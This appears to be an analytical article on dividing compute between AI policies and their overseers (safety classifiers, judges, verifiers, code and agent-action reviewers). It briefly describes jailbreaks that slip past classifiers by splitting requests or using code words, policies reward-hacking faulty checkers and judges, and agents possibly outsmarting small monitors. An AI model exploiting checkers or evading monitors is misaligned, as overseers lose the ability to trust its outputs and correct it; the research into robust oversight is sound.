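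Some attackers got past these classifiers by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces or having the model answer in code words. Anthropic therefore built a classifier that reads each output together with the request behind it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that people attacking this version found fewer than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt. The new classifier needed 50% more compute. If that is relative to the earlier classifiers, the overseer's share of inference compute would have risen to about 26%.

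Anthropic reduced the compute used for checking by splitting it into two stages. A probe on the model's own activations screens every exchange, and only suspicious ones go on to the classifier, which uses more compute. United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent* reports that about 5.5% of exchanges reach this second stage. Running a classifier with a 23.7% overhead on 5.5% of exchanges would add 1.3%, close to the roughly 1% that Anthropic reports for the whole system.

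The system that used less compute was also more robust. In about 198,000 attempts, attackers found one serious weakness and no jailbreak that worked across many requests. The system refused 0.05% of harmless requests, while the original classifiers added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. These tests are closer to training pressure than the sampling experiments, because the attackers deliberately searched for the checker's mistakes.

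OpenAI's checker reasons in writing about whether an output breaks a safety policy, and *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that this reasoning took up to 16% of total compute in some recent launches. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers first pick out the relevant content. OpenAI tends to release a model with strict policies and heavy checking, then adjust the policies as it learns about the risks, so 16% is a peak rather than a typical share.

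| Checker | Published figure | Overseer share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first classifiers | 23.7% added compute | 19% |
| Anthropic's two-stage system | About 1% added compute | About 1% |
| OpenAI's safety reasoning, at its highest | 16% of total compute | 16% |

Code review is harder to do with little compute, because any change could contain a bug. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated reviewer at OpenAI for code that people no longer have time to read thoroughly. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) reported that it reviews every proposed change to the company's internal code. The reviewer and the generator are the same Codex model, so the overseer share is roughly the reviewer's share of the tokens. If a review processes a quarter as many tokens as the coding did, its share is 20%. Reviews were much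 better when the model could consult the whole code base instead of just the change, but this requires processing more tokens.

OpenAI again limits how often the checker runs for agents that act on their own. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or denies a coding agent's requests to act outside its sandbox, the restricted environment it normally works in. Routine work inside the sandbox needs no approval, so the compute used for checking depends mainly on how often the coding agent makes these requests.

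## Experiments and calculations on a fixed training budget

Comparing ways to divide a training budget requires a separate training run for each division, so such comparisons are much rarer than at inference. Wilhelm and Kao made the most direct attempt, dividing a fixed budget among rollouts (the answers the policy generates during training), policy updates, and feedback from a reward model.

### Rollouts, updates and feedback

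Wilhelm and Kao used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 policies with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on maths problems. They used LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small set of added parameters. A larger policy takes more compute per token, so on the same budget, the 7-billion-parameter policy trained for about a fifth as many steps as the smallest one.

With the 3-billion-parameter policy, they compared five rewards:

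- The sparse reward checks only the final answer.
- The structured reward adds points for correct formatting.
- The dense reward gives partial credit for answers that are numerically close.
- The proxy process reward combines the final answer with an inexpensive estimate of how good the steps are.
- The process reward model, with 7 billion parameters, scores the individual steps of a solution.

The table shows the update share (the fraction of compute used for updates) that maximised each reward's own score. It also gives the best accuracy on 500 test problems and the best score for reasoning quality. All the reasoning-quality scores came from the same judge.

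| Reward | Best update share | Best accuracy | Best judge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.72 | 0.708 | |
| Structured | 0.72 | 0.698 | |
| Dense | 0.72 | 0.702 | 0.780 |
| Proxy process reward | 0.45 | 0.708 | 0.767 |
| Process reward model | 0.44 | 0.714 | 0.761 |

The process reward model beat the sparse reward, which takes almost no compute, by three problems out of 500. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the test can't reliably tell the two apart. The shared judge, however, preferred the policy trained with the dense reward.

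The best split also depended on the measure. Accuracy was usually highest with the most updating, while the judge's score was highest with a moderate amount.

The fall in the best update share from 0.72 to 0.44 looks like a large effect, but it follows almost entirely from how the paper counts compute. Suppose an update takes three times as much compute per token as a forward pass, reduced by the paper's factor of 0.85 for LoRA, and the policy trains once on everything it writes. For a policy of size N and a reward model of size R, the update share is then

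2.55 / (3.55 + R/N).

Policy learning's share of total compute is 0.72 without a reward model. It falls to 0.43 when a 3-billion-parameter policy is trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, which takes about two fifths of the total. Wilhelm and Kao warn that the lower share doesn't mean a policy needs less learning when it has a process reward model.

The experiment also tested whether the update share could predict the reward of runs left out of the fit. In the comparison of policy sizes, guessing the average reward was more accurate than any of the curves tested. The experiment gives researchers a useful way to report compute, but it doesn't identify a best split.

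### More training in place of a better verifier

A developer with an inaccurate verifier can improve it or train the policy for longer. *Rate or Fate?*, a theoretical and experimental study of noisy rewards, suggests that longer training can be enough. Suppose a verifier rejects a fraction p of right answers and accepts a fraction x of wrong ones, at random. A right answer then earns an average reward of 1 − p and a wrong one earns x. GRPO learns from the difference,

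J = 1 − p − x.

With errors of 20% in both directions, J is 0.6, so learning runs at about 60% of its normal speed and takes about 1.7 times as many steps. According to the theory in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), random errors change how fast the policy learns but not the result it eventually reaches, as long as J is positive.

Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (May 2026). They trained Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school maths, using an exact checker whose verdicts they flipped at random. The false-positive and false-negative rates each ranged from 0 to 50%, and the policy wrote 8, 16 or 32 answers per problem. They ran every combination, for a total of 108 runs per policy size.

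Each doubling of the number of answers raised final accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points for the larger policy and 6.2 for the smaller one. Raising both of the verifier's error rates from 30% to 40% lowers accuracy by about 16 points, according to the formula Mitsuhashi and colleagues fitted to the larger policy's results. Making up for that would take nearly five doublings, or about 27 times as many answers. The researchers conclude that compute is a poor substitute for an accurate verifier.

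The paper's fitted formula is less reliable at low error rates. It predicts that a verifier that accepts 30% of wrong answers trains a better policy than a perfect verifier does. The paper says that false rejections always hurt, but the formula predicts that they also help, up to a rate of about 27%. Accuracy probably stays fairly flat at low error rates and then drops steeply, which a quadratic can't fit closely.

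In additional runs where the verifier wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers at equal rates, more compute sometimes made up for the errors. The larger policy did better with a 30% error rate and 64 answers per problem than with a perfect verifier and 4 answers. The same was true of the smaller policy even at a 40% error rate. A developer can therefore recover the lost accuracy by generating 16 times as many answers, although a perfect verifier would usually give better results with that many answers too.

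The theory and the experiment may both be right. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that the theory's prediction about the endpoint holds without a KL penalty. With a penalty, the policy settles at a point that depends on J, so longer training won't necessarily close the gap. Mitsuhashi and colleagues used a small KL penalty and made only one pass over the training problems.

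Other experiments found smaller losses from random errors. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter policy to write short programs. At error rates of up to 20%, its average score stayed within 1 percentage point of the result with clean rewards. At 30%, it stayed within about 2 points.

All of these errors were random, so no policy could learn to trigger them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". The policy's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. When the same kind of fault worked only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it. More training can make up for random errors, but it also gives a policy more chances to find and reinforce exploitable ones.

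### The best share when returns are logarithmic

Nobody has trained policies and judges of many sizes at the same total compute to find the best share for the overseer. The creative-writing runs by Raychev and colleagues allow an estimate of that share, because their fit gives the gain from doubling the size of the policy or the judge.

Let P be the policy's size and R the judge's, and suppose the quality of the trained policy is

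Q = a log P + b log R.

Over a whole run, each parameter of the policy takes c operations and each parameter of the judge takes k, so the budget is C = cP + kR. If s is the overseer share, then P = (1 − s)C/c and R = sC/k. Substituting these gives

Q = a log(1 − s) + b log s + a log(C/c) + b log(C/k).

The last two terms don't depend on s. Setting the derivative of the rest to zero gives b/s = a/(1 − s), and therefore

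s = b / (a + b).

The same result holds for the Cobb–Douglas production function in economics, where each input gets a fixed share of spending whatever its price. Here c and k correspond to the prices, and they include the number of tokens each model processes. If the judge starts writing long reasoning, k rises and the developer should use a smaller judge, but the overseer's share of the budget stays the same.

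With answer-only judges, doubling the policy added 176 rating points and doubling the judge added 136, so the judge's best share of the compute is 136/312, or 44%. With reasoning judges, the gains were 119 and 116, which puts the judge's best share at 49%. These shares are rough estimates, since Raychev and colleagues caution that their slopes summarise a small set of runs and aren't a rule for dividing compute.

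For example, for the compute that their 8-billion-parameter policy and 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge used per story, the formula gives best sizes of about 5.4 billion parameters for the policy and 10.5 billion for the judge. If the judge wrote reasoning as long as a story before each verdict, the best sizes would be about 4.9 and 7.9 billion.

The policy's rating changes little near the best share. With answer-only judges, any share between 30% and 60% produces a policy rated at most 25 points below the best one, so the best policy would win no more than 54% of comparisons against it. At a share of 10%, the gap is 170 points and the best policy's win rate is 73%.

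### Testing the estimate against the original runs

The two settings with 12 billion total parameters provide a simple test of the fitted slopes, since they only swap the sizes of the policy and the judge. The table shows the lead that the slopes predict for the larger policy with the smaller judge, and its actual lead.

| Judges | Predicted lead | Actual lead |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | 40 points | 132 points |
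| Reasoning | 3 points | −86 points |

Both predictions are off by about 90 points. The fit's typical error is 51 points for a single run, or about 72 for the difference between two runs, so errors this large aren't extraordinary. But they are larger than the differences the formula is supposed to predict.

A comparison at equal compute also contradicts the formula. The formula predicted that the 4-billion-parameter policy with the 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge would beat the 8-billion-parameter policy with the 4-billion-parameter judge by 70 points, but it finished 15 points behind.

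The estimated share therefore depends heavily on which runs are used to calculate the slopes. The next table starts from the setting with 4 billion parameters on each side and uses slopes calculated from the larger models alone.

| Runs used | Best share, answer-only | Best share, reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 runs | 44% | 49% |
| Policy from 4B to 8B, judge from 4B to 8B | 21% | 68% |
| Policy from 4B to 8B, judge from 4B to 14B | 34% | 45% |

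These runs can't narrow the range much, because each setting has only one run. They also can't show whether a larger policy needs a larger judge to benefit from its size. If it does, the best share could differ from b/(a + b).

The estimate rests on several other assumptions:

- **One task.** The slopes come from creative writing. On a task where a larger judge adds almost nothing, as in *QUBRIC*, b is close to zero and so is the best share.
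- **One gold evaluator.** Another evaluator could give different slopes. A developer without the gold evaluator also couldn't identify the five best checkpoints behind each rating.
- **Fixed token counts.** A larger judge might write longer reasoning. Its cost would then grow faster than its size, and the best share would be lower.
- **No training cost for the judge.** If this cost is proportional to the judge's size, the 44% has to cover both training and scoring, which leaves room for a smaller judge.
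- **No penalty for hidden exploitation.** If the gold evaluator misses a fault that readers would mind, such as stories that nearly all begin with the same line, the slopes miss it too.

### Adding a cost for exploitation

Suppose hidden exploitation lowers the policy's true quality, and each doubling of the judge reduces that loss by h rating points. The judge's slope becomes b + h, and the best share rises to

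(b + h) / (a + b + h).

If the loss depends on the ratio of policy size to judge size, each doubling of the policy also adds h points to it. The policy's slope falls to a − h, and the best share is

(b + h) / (a + b).

The table shows both versions.

| h | Answer-only, judge size matters | Answer-only, size ratio matters | Reasoning, judge size matters | Reasoning, size ratio matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
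| 0 | 44% | 44% | 49% | 49% |
| 50 | 51% | 60% | 58% | 71% |
| 100 | 57% | 76% | 64% | 92% |

Nobody has measured h. For scale, a 50-point advantage corresponds to a win rate of 57%. In Wang's runs, the depth of exploitation followed the judge's ability more closely than the judge's advantage over the policy, which gives some support to the smaller increases.

Some faults, such as accepting a lone opening brace, don't shrink as judges grow. For these faults, h is zero, so under the formula there is no reason to enlarge the judge, even if the loss is severe.

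### Arguments for a larger share

One argument for giving more compute to overseers is that safety methods should improve with compute as fast as the policies they oversee. Noam Brown presented this view on behalf of Stephen McAleer in the talk *High-Compute Alignment & Control*. McAleer argues that a little alignment training at the end of a long reinforcement learning run won't be enough, because the model may behave well only on the tasks that this training covers. He also expects capable agents to outsmart the small, trusted models that monitor them.

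McAleer proposes training a robust grader through a contest in which one model searches for outputs that fool the grader and the grader learns to recognise them. The developer would then use the grader throughout reinforcement learning and again in deployment. The contest would require a large, one-off addition to the overseer's compute budget.

Brown disagreed with part of this while presenting it. He thinks weaker models may be able to monitor stronger ones, because monitoring is the easier task. He also noted that the contest relies on known correct answers to show when the grader has been fooled, so the grader's robustness might not carry over to tasks without such answers.

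Even if McAleer is right, the argument supports giving the overseer more compute, but not necessarily a larger share of the budget. Under the logarithmic formula, the best share stays at 44% for every budget, so a hundredfold increase in total compute gives the overseer a hundred times as much. The share should rise only if returns to the policy diminish faster than returns to the overseer. In the inference experiments, the best share for checking rose with the budget, but no training study has shown the same.

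The compute needed to run the policy after training is a more practical reason to give the overseer a larger share. If a developer expects to use as much compute running the finished policy, without the judge, as training it, each policy parameter requires twice as much compute in total, while each judge parameter requires the same amount as before. By the formula, the overseer's best share of training compute rises from 44% to 61%, because a better judge lets the developer deploy a smaller policy of the same quality.

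Developers may be able to make a judge more robust without making it larger. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned judges on short strings that had fooled them. The fine-tuning cut the average number of wrongly accepted answers during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that such answers had caused. A new search still found strings that fooled the improved judges 9 to 31% of the time, so one round of fine-tuning may not be enough for a long training run.

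### Arguments for a smaller share

On tasks with exact checks, a developer can get accurate rewards with almost no compute and use nearly all of the budget on the policy. Small additions can fix many of the mistakes that simple checkers make. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers wrongly reject 7 to 14% of correct maths answers on average, often because of notation. One method sends only the rejected answers to a 1.5-billion-parameter model. It improved the policy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. Another method that combines rules with a model improved the policy by 2.3 points but made training 25.7% longer.

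Many tasks have no such check, and those that exist can be incomplete. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which a model searched for weaknesses in a sample of software tasks. For 28.5% of the tasks, it found a fix that passed the tests but was known to be incorrect. A check can also be too coarse to learn from. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* saved compute on the overseer by rewarding a policy only for the final outcome, but this wasted most of the policy's compute because 137 of 150 training steps gave no learning signal.

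Inexpensive judges can also work well when answers can't be checked exactly. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) trained policies to answer medical, legal and financial questions, using up to 12 different judges. Three frontier models then graded the results. The policies trained with Gemma 4 26B, an open model, as the judge scored on average 1 point below the best policy in each comparison and achieved 95% of the available improvement. Grading with Gemma cost 98.8% less than grading with the frontier models.

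Most of that saving comes from Gemma's lower price per token. In the researchers' cost test, Claude Opus 4.6 processed about four times as many tokens as Gemma but cost about 296 times as much. The researchers never trained a policy with the frontier graders, so the experiment doesn't show how much better such a policy would have been.

Although the judge was inexpensive, it accounts for about 37% of the budget when measured in hardware time. Grading 96,000 answers with Gemma would take about 14 hours on an H100 chip, and training the 8-billion-parameter policy took about 24 chip-hours. The judge's share is close to the logarithmic estimate for a very different task.

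Using too little compute for the judge could make the policy worse. With the weakest judge, a 1.7-billion-parameter policy's answers shrank to about one token. An 8-billion-parameter policy trained with its own starting model as the judge scored 0.08 on the hard medical questions, half of what it scored before training. That judge agreed with the frontier graders about as well as Gemma did, so Plesner and colleagues couldn't have predicted the failure from agreement alone.

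Each further improvement in oversight takes more compute than the last. If quality rises with the logarithm of judge size, moving from 8 to 16 billion parameters improves quality by the same amount as moving from 1 to 2 billion but takes eight times as much extra compute. Enlarging the policy has the same diminishing returns, so they alone don't justify a smaller share for either model. The formula already accounts for diminishing returns in both.

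A developer may also be able to combine oversight methods that use different amounts of compute. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) found that, under some conditions, splitting a fixed labeling budget between cheap and high-quality labels worked much better than buying only one kind. The equivalent in reinforcement learning would be to use a low-compute judge for most steps and a trusted checker for the rest. How much compute this saves depends on the low-compute judge's faults. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, using an exact checker on every tenth step turned a lasting plateau into a delay. Preventing a complete collapse required the exact checker on every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the text that fooled the faulty judge.
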